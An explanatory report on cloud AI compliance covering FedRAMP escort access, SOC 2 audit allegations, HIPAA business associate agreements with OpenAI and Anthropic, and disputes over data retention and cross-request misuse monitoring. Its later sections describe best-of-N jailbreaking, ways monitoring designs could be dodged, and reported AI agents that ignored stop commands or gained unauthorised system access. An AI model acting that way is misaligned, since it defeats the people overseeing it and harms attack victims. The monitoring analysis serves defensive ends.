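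Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on defence systems in July 2025 and promised similar steps for GCC, the cheaper government version of its cloud, according to ProPublica. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a letter of concern, an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. The letter was a milder penalty than a "cure notice", which could have led to the end of contracts (ProPublica, *Pentagon Warns Microsoft*, 2025).

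The department's new rules, which ProPublica reported in September, address questions the audits missed. Maintenance staff must come from non-adversarial countries, and their escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned. Logs must identify both the worker and the escort, give their countries of origin and record the commands. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* notes that Congress put the ban into Section 1692 of the annual defence law in December. According to ProPublica, the ban covers both direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That wording matters because Microsoft had defended escorting by saying the engineers had no direct access. Engineers in other countries can still work under escort. The defence department did not respond when ProPublica asked in December about the status of the audit and the investigation.

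### Private audits and the Delve allegations

The evidence against the compliance start-up Delve is weaker than the evidence on GCC High because it comes mainly from an anonymous writer and leaked draft reports. According to IANS, the writer alleges that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests. If the allegations are true, the affected Type 2 reports provide very little assurance.

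Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts the number of SOC 2 reports in the leak analysis at 494 and the price of a package covering SOC 2, ISO 27001 and health privacy at $6,000 to $15,000. Captain Compliance sells compliance products, so its account calls for some caution. Delve points to the independent auditors and says it gave customers standard templates, not pre-filled evidence. A draft with its conclusions already written could fit either account. The auditors' working papers would show whether anyone did the tests. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* that technology firms have distanced themselves from Delve, but that shows only that they feared for their reputations.

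Even an honest assessor can be misled. Dudley and Burke report that federal prosecutors have charged a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

### What to ask for beyond the certificate

A buyer should ask for the full audit report, which providers usually share under a confidentiality agreement, and read the auditor's opinion first. In a SOC 2 report, an "unqualified" opinion has no reservations, while a "qualified" one is favourable except on named points. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence should qualify the opinion or decline to give one. FedRAMP's 2024 reviewers faced roughly the same lack of evidence with GCC High. The buyer should also look up the audit firm's licence and latest peer review. This takes a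 few minutes and would expose the crudest frauds.

The system description sets out the scope. It should name the product the buyer is getting and the suppliers the auditor left out. If a model provider's report excludes the cloud company whose servers run the model, the buyer needs that company's report as well. Buyers can also ask which components the assessor tested, since a certificate for a large suite can rest on a close look at only a few of them.

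A Type 2 report lists each test and its result, including exceptions, where a control failed. For example, the auditor might have sampled 25 people who left the company and found that three of their accounts stayed active for a month. A few exceptions are normal if the company fixes them promptly, but the same exception two years in a row is a bad sign. A clean report deserves closer scrutiny if the auditor mostly "inspected the policy" and seldom sampled real events.

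Open weaknesses appear in a separate document, which FedRAMP calls the plan of action and milestones. It lists known problems with dates for fixing them. Agencies can request it with the rest of the package, but a private company generally has to ask the provider. Some providers will reasonably refuse to describe unrepaired flaws, because the details would help an attacker. They can still say how many serious flaws are open and how old the oldest is.

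These documents may not reveal an arrangement like the escorts, so the buyer has to ask directly who can access the running systems, which countries they work from, who employs them, and whether the people supervising them can understand what they do. A hospital or bank should have the answers written into its contract, so that the provider has to report any changes.

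## Patient records and the business associate agreement

US law requires a model provider that handles patient data for a clinic to put its promises about that data in a written contract, called a business associate agreement (BAA). The law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, which applies to most doctors, hospitals and health insurers. It protects health information that can be tied to a person, called protected health information (PHI). A company that handles PHI for a doctor, hospital or insurer covered by HIPAA is a business associate.

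### What HIPAA requires of a supplier

A business associate may use PHI only as its contract and the law allow. It must protect electronic PHI as HIPAA's Security Rule requires, for example by controlling access and analysing its risks. It must also report breaches to its customer within 60 days of discovering them and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions.

A clinic can lawfully send a patient's record to a model provider only if it has a business associate agreement (BAA) with the provider and a permitted purpose, such as treatment or billing. Without a BAA, the transfer is illegal even if the provider keeps the record secure. The BAA also gives the clinic a claim if the provider breaches it, but it doesn't make the provider's computers more secure.

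HIPAA has no equivalent of FedRAMP certification. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, does not certify products and mostly investigates after a complaint or a breach. Any "HIPAA certified" badge therefore comes from a private company. Anthropic lists a "HIPAA-ready configuration (BAA available)" beside its ISO and SOC 2 credentials, which describes a group of settings and a contract rather than a certification. OpenAI tells API customers that accepting its BAA does not by itself make their application compliant.

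### The delayed revision of the Security Rule

HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalised it. The government now classes the proposal as a "long-term action", according to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026). The previous target for final action was May 2026. The changes would be the first to the rule since 2013.

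The proposal's most useful change for buyers of hosted models would require them to obtain written verification from each business associate, at least once a year, that it has certain technical safeguards in place. At present a clinic can sign a BAA and never ask for such evidence. The proposal would also end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. An organisation may now replace an addressable measure, such as encryption, with a reasonable alternative if it documents why.

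The EHR Association, the trade body for makers of electronic record systems, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that HHS would require encryption consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

HHS finished a different HIPAA rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing it. The rule changes the Privacy Rule to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights to their own information, according to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026). The Security Rule of 2013 still applies.

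### OpenAI's addendum and its versions

OpenAI has published a standard Healthcare Addendum with a BAA attached, and its version number suggests it dates from November 2024. New API customers now accept a later agreement, the Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum, which an administrator first downloads from the account settings. That agreement includes OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), dated July 9, which OpenAI may revise. The 2024 text may still bind customers who signed it, and it shows how OpenAI divides the responsibilities. A new customer should check each clause of the 2024 text, especially the liability cap, against the downloaded copy.

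**Eligible services.** The range of services that customers can use with PHI has changed most. In 2024 customers could send PHI only through ChatGPT Enterprise or API endpoints that stored nothing. (An endpoint is the address within an API for one function, such as chat or file upload.) In January 2026 OpenAI listed 21 eligible endpoints, including those for stored files and batch jobs, and allowed PHI there "even if data is retained" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's current list, *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, has 23.

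API customers now generally need what OpenAI calls Modified Retention, which can mean ZDR or any of three looser arrangements. Under one of these, Eyes Off, OpenAI still logs prompts and answers, but people review them only if the law requires it. OpenAI chooses the arrangement unless the customer has signed separate terms. The BAA alone does not guarantee ZDR, so a clinic that wants OpenAI to store nothing must negotiate for it.

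**Permitted uses.** OpenAI may use PHI to provide the service, meet its legal duties and carry out its own "management and administration". It may pass PHI to others for management and administration if they give reasonable assurances of confidentiality. HIPAA normally limits the use of PHI to the minimum a task needs, but in the 2024 text the parties agree that everything the customer sends is within that limit. If a doctor pastes in a patient's whole history to summarise one visit, the clinic is responsible for having sent more than the task needed.

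**Breach reporting.** OpenAI must report improper disclosures and security incidents "promptly" after discovering them. The agreement sets no number of days, so HIPAA's 60-day limit is the only fixed deadline. OpenAI must also supply the information the clinic needs to notify patients and regulators. The agreement treats failed attacks, such as port scans and wrong passwords, as already reported, which is reasonable because a large provider sees them all the time.

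**Inspection and deletion.** HHS can examine OpenAI's records on PHI, but the addendum gives the customer no such right. When the agreement ends, the customer can ask OpenAI to certify that it has returned or destroyed all PHI.

The customer must test the service for accuracy in its own work and let only trained, suitably licensed people use the results in health care. It must obtain any necessary consents and must not present the output as written by a human. It must also match each output to the right patient. If a clinic's software files one patient's summary in another's chart, the clinic is responsible under the addendum, regardless of how the mix-up began.

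OpenAI accepts no liability for any diagnosis, treatment or advice. In the current *Service terms*, it also tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient, and not to use it to analyse medical images or ECG traces. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribes penicillin, the BAA does not help the clinic, because it deals with confidentiality and no confidential information has leaked.

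OpenAI may also terminate the BAA on notice if its automated checks point to persistent or serious violations, or if it reasonably suspects misuse of Modified Retention. The clinic must then stop sending PHI through the API, possibly with little warning, so it needs a way to keep working without the model.

The rules for ChatGPT changed within months. In the March 2026 edition of the guide, OpenAI barred PHI from web search in ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces because queries could reach outside search companies. The BAA now covers web search in eligible workspaces, which search OpenAI's own index of web pages and send no queries to outside providers. Such frequent changes can make the documents inconsistent. The July guide excludes the cloud version of Codex from the BAA, while the current feature list includes it. Since the guide is part of the contract, a cautious customer would get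 written confirmation before using cloud Codex with PHI.

### Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API

According to an older help page, Anthropic also used to offer its BAA only for the API and only to customers who qualified for zero data retention. It now has a HIPAA-ready version of the API that protects data with encryption, access controls and audit logs for as long as the data is stored. This version does not need zero data retention because HIPAA allows organisations to store PHI if they safeguard it. The change also gives clinics access to Anthropic's strongest models, which require 30 days' retention.

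Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API covers ordinary messages, PDFs sent inside a message, prompt caching and web search. It also covers tools that run on the customer's own machines, such as the memory tool. The API rejects requests that use code execution, stored files, batch processing or the tool that fetches web pages, and returns an error that names the feature.

A developer can't predict these limits from what Anthropic stores. For example, Anthropic keeps nothing after fetching a web page, yet it blocks that tool for health customers. It also allows requests that use its browser-use tool, even though the BAA doesn't cover them. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about connections to outside tools through MCP. The developer documentation lists the feature as ineligible, which should produce an error. A help article describes it as usable but says the BAA doesn't cover data sent to third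 parties. Under either description, the BAA doesn't cover patient data sent to outside tools through MCP, so patient data should not go through it.

The BAA also excludes the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their accounts and try out prompts. If a developer at the clinic pastes a real visit note there to test a prompt, the agreement does not cover that use, even if the finished application is fully compliant. Anthropic covers the listed message features only under BAAs accepted after April 1, 2026, so customers who signed earlier may have to sign again.

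Anthropic shares the detailed configuration guide on request. Spencer (2026), in *Before You Put PHI Into Claude*, reviewed that guide and the August version of the BAA. He works for BastionGPT, which sells a competing product built partly on Claude. That may explain his emphasis on the burdens, but buyers can easily check his specific claims against their own copies. He reports that Anthropic must give notice of a breach within ten business days, a firmer promise than OpenAI's "promptly".

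Spencer also found that customers warrant that anything they submit contrary to the guide is not PHI. If a nurse types a patient's name into a prohibited field, the clinic may have broken its contract as well as exposed the name. He adds that Claude's web search sends parts of queries to outside search companies after an automatic filter tries to remove identifying details. OpenAI's use of its own index seems safer here because it doesn't depend on a filter catching every name.

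### Buying the same model through a cloud company

If a clinic buys a model from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, it usually needs the cloud company's BAA instead of the model maker's.

In *BAA for Azure Foundry models*, Tran (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to get a BAA for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. Microsoft staff replied that the company's standard data protection terms already include one for customers on its main business agreements, with no separate agreement for each model. They added that the default retention period is 30 days and that "managed" customers can apply to reduce it to zero.

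Anthropic requires customers using Claude on Foundry to have a BAA with Anthropic itself and a HIPAA configuration on their Azure subscription. A clinic should follow these instructions rather than a less strict forum answer, which offers little protection if the contract terms differ.

Amazon's customers can choose between two similar products, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Amazon's BAA applies to Bedrock. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data and does not offer HIPAA readiness. A clinic with an Amazon BAA could easily choose Claude Platform on AWS and wrongly assume that it is protected.

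Google also signs BAAs with its cloud customers, according to a statement quoted by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Anthropic's BAA does not cover Claude on Google's Agent Platform, so the clinic has to rely on Google's BAA there.

Taction Software's *BAAs With OpenAI, Anthropic, and AWS Bedrock* warns that BAA coverage varies between endpoints, features and subcontractors, and that most healthcare teams that fail their first compliance review fail on this point. Taction builds software for health companies and benefits if compliance looks difficult, but the warning is fair. A clinic's application also needs a database and log storage, and the cloud company's BAA must cover both.

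### A clinic of 20 clinicians

Suppose a clinic's 20 clinicians each see 15 patients a day and want a model to turn their rough visit notes into summaries. The plans that a 20-person organisation would normally buy are unsuitable for patient records because no BAA covers them. OpenAI offers no BAA for the consumer versions of ChatGPT or for ChatGPT Business, and Spencer quotes Anthropic's help centre as excluding Claude's individual and Team plans from its BAA.

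OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free product for verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Each clinician can sign an individual BAA in the settings. Twenty accounts would cost nothing, but the clinic would have no central control over them, and its receptionists and billing staff could not have accounts. An employed doctor may also lack the authority to sign for the clinic's records. The product suits a doctor practising alone much better.

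ChatGPT for Healthcare fits the clinic because one BAA covers all its users and OpenAI gives administrators audit logs and central control over access. The clinic signs the BAA before anyone enters a real note, then sets up the login system and confirms that each user may see PHI. OpenAI disables three features by default because its BAA does not cover them: "improved memory", which draws on past chats; internet access for code; and tasks triggered by events in connected apps. The clinic should leave them off, although an administrator can turn them on for work that does not involve PHI.

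The clinic also has to encrypt its laptops and phones, since the app may store unfinished messages on them. Staff must keep patients' names out of support tickets and screenshots sent to OpenAI. After checking a summary, the clinician copies it into the clinic's own record system, because OpenAI does not allow customers to keep official patient records in ChatGPT.

Claude Enterprise is a similar option. According to *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, Anthropic offers it through self-service and sales staff. Its BAA covers chat, web search and projects once the account's primary owner activates HIPAA compliance and accepts the agreement. If the clinic wants summaries inside its own software, it can use either company's API. OpenAI's self-service BAA requires an established history of API use, so a new customer may have to email the company to request a BAA. Once an administrator enables HIPAA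 support on either API, the clinic cannot switch it off, so a separate account is worth creating for other work.

Many clinics will instead buy note-taking software from a vendor that uses one of these APIs. The clinic then signs a BAA with the vendor, and the vendor needs its own with the model provider. The clinic should ask which provider the vendor uses and whether that second agreement covers every feature in the product.

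Whether common choices stay inside the agreement depends on the provider:

| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | Inside, in ChatGPT for Healthcare | Inside, except with dynamic filtering |
| Uploading a file for storage | Inside | Blocked; a PDF within the message is allowed |
| Batch of overnight summaries | Inside, through the API with Modified Retention | Blocked |
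| Running code | Inside ChatGPT for Healthcare, without internet access | Blocked |
| Sending notes to an outside app | The app's supplier needs its own agreement | The app's supplier needs its own agreement |
| Doctor's personal consumer account | Outside | Outside |

Staff use of personal chatbot accounts is probably the greatest danger in practice. A misconfigured API may return an error, but nothing stops a doctor from pasting a patient note into a chatbot on a private phone. The clinic can reduce that risk by making the approved tool just as easy to open and telling staff clearly which account to use.

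### The liability cap and the cost of a breach

The 2024 addendum caps OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $1 million and three times the customer's fees for the 12 months before the claim. Three times the fees exceeds $1 million only for customers who pay more than about $333,000 a year, so the clinic's cap would be $1 million.

If the clinic has 30,000 patients and a failure at OpenAI exposes notes on all of them, the cap comes to about $33 per patient. That would easily pay for notification letters, but investigators, lawyers and a settlement could cost far more. If the breach affects only one clinician's 1,500 patients, the cap is about $667 per patient, which leaves much more money for those costs. Large customers can be worse off. A hospital group with a million patients that pays $600,000 a year would have a cap of $1.8 million, or $1.80 per patient, which is hardly more than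 the cost of posting the letters.

The clinic might not recover even the capped amount. The addendum generally excludes indirect losses, such as lost revenue, and the parties could argue over which costs of a breach count as indirect. That exclusion does not apply when a party breaches the sections on eligible services and healthcare use, where most duties fall on the customer. A clinic that sent PHI through an ineligible feature could therefore owe OpenAI indirect damages, and the addendum would not cap them because it limits only OpenAI's liability.

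The clinic can do more to limit its losses by keeping the data for less time. By default, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations for the life of the agreement unless someone deletes them. If each of the 20 clinicians had 15 visits a day for 220 working days a year, they would produce 66,000 notes a year, and the workspace would hold almost 200,000 after three years. With a one-month retention period, the workspace would hold about 5,500.

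The cap is also irrelevant if the breach is the clinic's own fault. If a thief gets into the workspace with a receptionist's reused password, OpenAI may have met all its obligations, in which case the clinic or its insurer pays the full cost. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own server doesn't need a BAA with a model provider, but it or its insurer pays the full cost of every breach, and the clinic also pays to run the system.

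## Zero data retention and the monitoring of misuse

A clinic can delete its old notes so that a breach would expose less, but it does not control the copies that a model provider keeps to monitor for misuse. OpenAI usually keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Organisations that cannot accept such logs ask for zero data retention (ZDR). In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its strongest models. After the dispute that followed, OpenAI and Anthropic offered systems in which the customer stores the text and software searches it for misuse.

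### Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR

OpenAI offers approved API customers two long-standing alternatives to the default. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the logs, except for images and files in rare cases, and leaves every feature available. ZDR keeps content out of the logs in the same way and also turns off storage in the main text interfaces, even if a developer has set responses to be saved.

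Suppose a law firm's research tool lets a lawyer reopen yesterday's conversation. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the tool can store the conversation with OpenAI. Under ZDR, the firm has to store the conversation itself and send it again with the next question.

An administrator can choose a setting for the whole organisation and override it for a single project, even turning both protections off. A compliance officer should therefore check each project's settings as well as the contract. Anthropic turns ZDR on separately for each organisation, so a new account for a subsidiary starts without it.

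### What ZDR leaves out

The exception that customers encounter most often is for features that must store data to work. OpenAI's documentation lists 28 API endpoints, of which 13 are eligible for ZDR. The other 15 include those for uploaded files, overnight batches, long-running agents and fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's examples). Even some eligible endpoints store data briefly. For example, when a program requests an answer in the background, OpenAI keeps the answer on disk for about ten minutes so that the program can collect it.

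Anthropic's standard ZDR arrangement covers its API but not the Claude Console, the Excel add-in or the chat applications in its Team and Enterprise plans. A company can truthfully say it has ZDR with Anthropic while most of its staff use an application with ordinary retention.

OpenAI also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whatever the customer's settings, because the law requires it to report such material. Classifiers make mistakes, so if a hospital sends photographs of injured children, an OpenAI reviewer may occasionally see one.

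Anthropic's exception for flagged content is wider, since it lets the company keep all the prompts and answers in a session for up to two years. A court order or other legal duty can also override ZDR at either company.

A provider can also withdraw ZDR for a particular model. OpenAI reserves the right to do this for a specific customer after written notice, and it then moves the customer to Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can instead impose Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged content. Anthropic excluded two new models from ZDR for all customers.

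### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to all customers, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs for both must be stored for 30 days on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

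Anthropic applies this rule to its Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities go well beyond those of earlier models and create more risk if misused. By November, the six Covered Models were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Other Claude models keep their existing terms.

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements could not use Fable 5 on the terms they had negotiated. Their requests to the model failed with an error until they turned retention on for a workspace, a separate area within their account. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes the retention rule as overriding earlier ZDR agreements, which is slightly too strong because Anthropic did not begin storing these customers' data unless they turned retention on.

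When the models launched on Amazon Bedrock, customers who wanted them turned on a setting called provider_data_share. Three days later, Amazon withdrew access for everyone at Anthropic's request, citing a US export-control directive, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Teams that had changed the setting for their whole account then had to change it back. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock, and Amazon now stores the retained data itself and does not share it with model providers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

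Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, also declined because running its verified tests would have exposed the questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt it.

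OpenAI did not follow. On August 19, it said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it wanted to keep offering ZDR, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. On September 1, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company developed EFS with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR, but only for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic may change or withdraw this concession.

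The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Under EFS, someone must still store the text for a time, but the customer can now store it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a public beta followed in November.

### The argument for looking across requests

The older safety checks that work with zero data retention (ZDR) examine each request separately, and the provider then discards the text. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that this misses some of the most serious misuse.

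Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 versions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. The filter checks each attempt without reference to earlier ones, but software that could search the past month's records would find hundreds of similar refusals from one account.

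A provider could probably catch that attack without storing any text, by counting refusals. An attacker whose requests all look harmless is harder to catch. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Neither question would necessarily trigger a refusal, so the monitoring software needs the earlier text, or at least a good summary of it, to connect them.

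Pogorelec cites a September threat report from Anthropic on one such attack, against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

Most customers with ZDR are established businesses, but Anthropic says that thieves steal these businesses' login details and can then send requests under a trusted name. Without a record of normal traffic, a provider would find it hard to notice that a criminal was using a bank's account.

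The model itself can also misbehave. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent working on a long task may keep acting after the user has told it to stop. This might be visible only in the whole sequence of requests, because a single request can contain just a normal command. Anthropic had reported on July 30 that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

These examples are strong reasons to keep some record across requests. They are weaker support for keeping it for 30 days in particular, since Anthropic says only that detection needs data from "a meaningful period of time". They also do not show that the provider has to hold the record.

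Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that the real disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI is over how much raw text the provider needs. In his summary, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert.

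### The regulated customers' objection

Anthropic says customers generally accepted that retaining data was useful for security. Many in regulated industries still found it hard to use a model whose provider kept their data.

Part of the difficulty is contractual. Once a provider stores a bank's data, the bank must trust another supplier with sensitive records. It has to notify customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. A software company that has promised its clients zero retention faces the same problem with every client. This is a lot of work for one model, and the provider could change its retention rule again with the next.

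Customers also objected to review by outsiders. Rules restrict who may see a law firm's privileged documents, a bank's inside information and a drug company's safety reports. The customer's own staff have the training and clearance to read such material, but even a careful and honest Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to.

The conversations that trigger flags may be some of the most sensitive. When a bank's security team asks Claude to help test the bank's defences, the team's prompts look much like an attacker's and describe real weaknesses. Under the June rule, an approved Anthropic reviewer could read such a conversation if the software flagged it, and Anthropic could keep it for up to two years. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe, so customers could not predict which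 conversations would be affected.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These are good controls against curious employees, but a copy still exists outside the customer's control. In Europe, such copies are also awkward to approve under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and under the rules for health and financial records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

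The objection is strongest where the law restricts who may read the data. It is weaker for a clinic that uses Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API, which does not require zero data retention.

### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank and uses it over three days to plan a break-in at another company. Each request to OpenAI's model passes the checks on individual interactions and gets an answer.

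Under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the prompts and answers are stored on infrastructure the bank controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. If it detects the attack, the bank receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, for example "cyberattack, high", and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff do not get the conversations, even after a flag.

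The bank investigates in its own systems, finds that the requests did not come from its developer and replaces the key. If OpenAI has suspended the account by mistake, the bank can appeal and choose what to share as evidence. This protects the bank's privacy better than routine review, but OpenAI has to judge the case from a label, so the bank may need to hand over some of the text it wanted to protect to regain access.

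OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. In August it said its staff have no copy of those keys and so cannot read the text. Its documentation on Private Retention is less definite. It allows human review of the encrypted logs if the law requires it, an exception that would have little use if nobody at OpenAI could decrypt them. This exception may cover only flagged images of child abuse, but a customer should ask who can decrypt the rest.

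OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers to one, with an appendix relevant to Private Retention. A separate guide explains what customers must configure to use the version with their own storage. The August announcement did not explain at what point the software decrypts the text, so a buyer should obtain both documents before signing and check them for this.

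### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

With EFS, the same bank would first set up storage in its own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, and create an encryption key there. When a developer, or the thief, sends Claude a request, the system transfers the prompt and the answer to the bank's storage. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner keeps a copy.

Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the stored traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. If they find something, they create a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can collect the report from the storage or through an API and add it to the system that holds its other security alerts. The bank's own staff then look up the conversations and decide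 what happened.

Which company runs the monitoring depends on where the bank buys Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays within that provider's environment. Customers there rely on Amazon or Google to protect the text, as they do for their other cloud data.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options within EFS, and each one applies only if the customer chooses it. A bank that set up the storage but not fully automated review would lack the option that rules out reading by Anthropic's staff.

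The September announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, but it doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives each flag's category and severity, as OpenAI does. This matters if the customer ignores a flag.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | EFS with all three options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the stored text sits | With Anthropic, or in the Amazon or Google cloud | On infrastructure the customer controls | In the customer's cloud account |
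| Who controls the encryption key | Anthropic or the cloud provider; some customers can add their own key | The customer | The customer |
| What automated software reads | Retained prompts and answers | Related prompts and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through logged access | Category and severity of the alert | No conversations |
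| Who investigates | The provider | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

### Whether staff can see what the software reads

Both companies say that their staff cannot see the customer's content, but their software has to read the text to find a pattern in it. Encrypting the text with the customer's key therefore does not keep it from the provider's systems. The chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design EFS, says that the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

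Anthropic already offers customer-managed keys for other data. According to Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, the customer creates a key in Amazon's key management service and gives Anthropic access to it. Anthropic's help pages explain that its systems then use the key when they need it, and that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation. The customer can see when Anthropic used the key and can revoke its access. But the log would not normally show what the software did with the text after decrypting it.

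An employee who wanted to read the text could try to change the monitoring software, perhaps by adding code to copy certain conversations to another server. Ordinary precautions make this difficult, such as requiring a second engineer to approve each change and restricting what the software can send out. The customer can't check those precautions from its own cloud account, so it must rely on the provider's word or an auditor's. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design by early September.

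Confidential computing could let the customer verify more of the promise. In principle, the customer would release the key only after the hardware had proved which version of the monitoring software was running. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for this approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, saying that it can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but that problems remain with software updates, appeals and incidents.

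A provider has to update its detection software often because attackers change their methods, and someone has to confirm that each new version still sends out only the permitted signal. A customer that insists on approving every version may delay an urgent fix, but if it accepts updates automatically, it is again trusting the provider to limit what the software sends.

The claim about staff is therefore believable as a rule about permission, but the published descriptions do not show that access is technically impossible. Gogia similarly says that OpenAI's system is feasible but hard to verify. For a customer that can secure its own storage, the new designs are still clearly better than the June rule. Someone who broke into Anthropic's storage would not find a month of the customer's conversations there, and no reviewer would open them in a normal investigation.

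They are not zero retention in the original sense, though. Under ordinary ZDR, a company could choose to keep no copy of a conversation anywhere, but now it has to keep one for the monitoring to work. A hacker or a court may be able to get that copy, which could also include things the company used to delete on purpose.

The designs also have a safety weakness, because they work best when the customer is the victim, as with the stolen key. If an administrator runs the attack, the report may go to that same person, who could dismiss it. This is a good reason to send the provider some alert, even if it never sees the text, since it can at least suspend the account. Both companies also keep running their real-time checks, which a dishonest customer would still have to get past.

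### What a small customer has to run and pay for

A small company first needs the provider's approval. Completing the application form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* does not guarantee access. OpenAI approves ZDR customers individually and has additional technical requirements for Private Safety Processing.

If the company is accepted for EFS, it needs a cloud account with storage, an encryption key, access rules and audit logs. It has to make sure only the monitoring software and a few employees can open the stored conversations. It should also delete old conversations on a schedule, because an archive that is never deleted would be a greater risk than the provider's 30-day log.

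Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage, for each read and write, and for moving data out. Suppose a ten-person software firm's coding agents send 1,000 requests a day, each with about 800 kilobytes of code and conversation. A 30-day window would hold 24 gigabytes, which costs about a dollar a month to store at typical cloud prices. But if software outside the firm's cloud reread the whole window every day, it would move 720 gigabytes a month, which would cost about $65 at nine cents per gigabyte. The firm should therefore ask where the monitoring runs and how often it reads the data.

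Staff time will probably cost much more than storage. Someone has to receive the Safety Cases, including at weekends, and know how to tell a stolen key from a colleague's unusual project. A large bank already has such a team. A small firm would have to train an employee or pay an outside security company, which would then need permission to read the conversations. As Gogia says of OpenAI's design, zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

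Many small customers can avoid this by using a Claude model that is not on the Covered Models list, since ordinary ZDR still applies to those models. A firm that needs Fable for some of its work can create a new workspace with 30-day retention and keep ZDR in the others. The workspace has to be new because the default one always follows the organisation's setting. Developers could then use Fable for public code, and the firm could send client documents to an older model that is still under ZDR.

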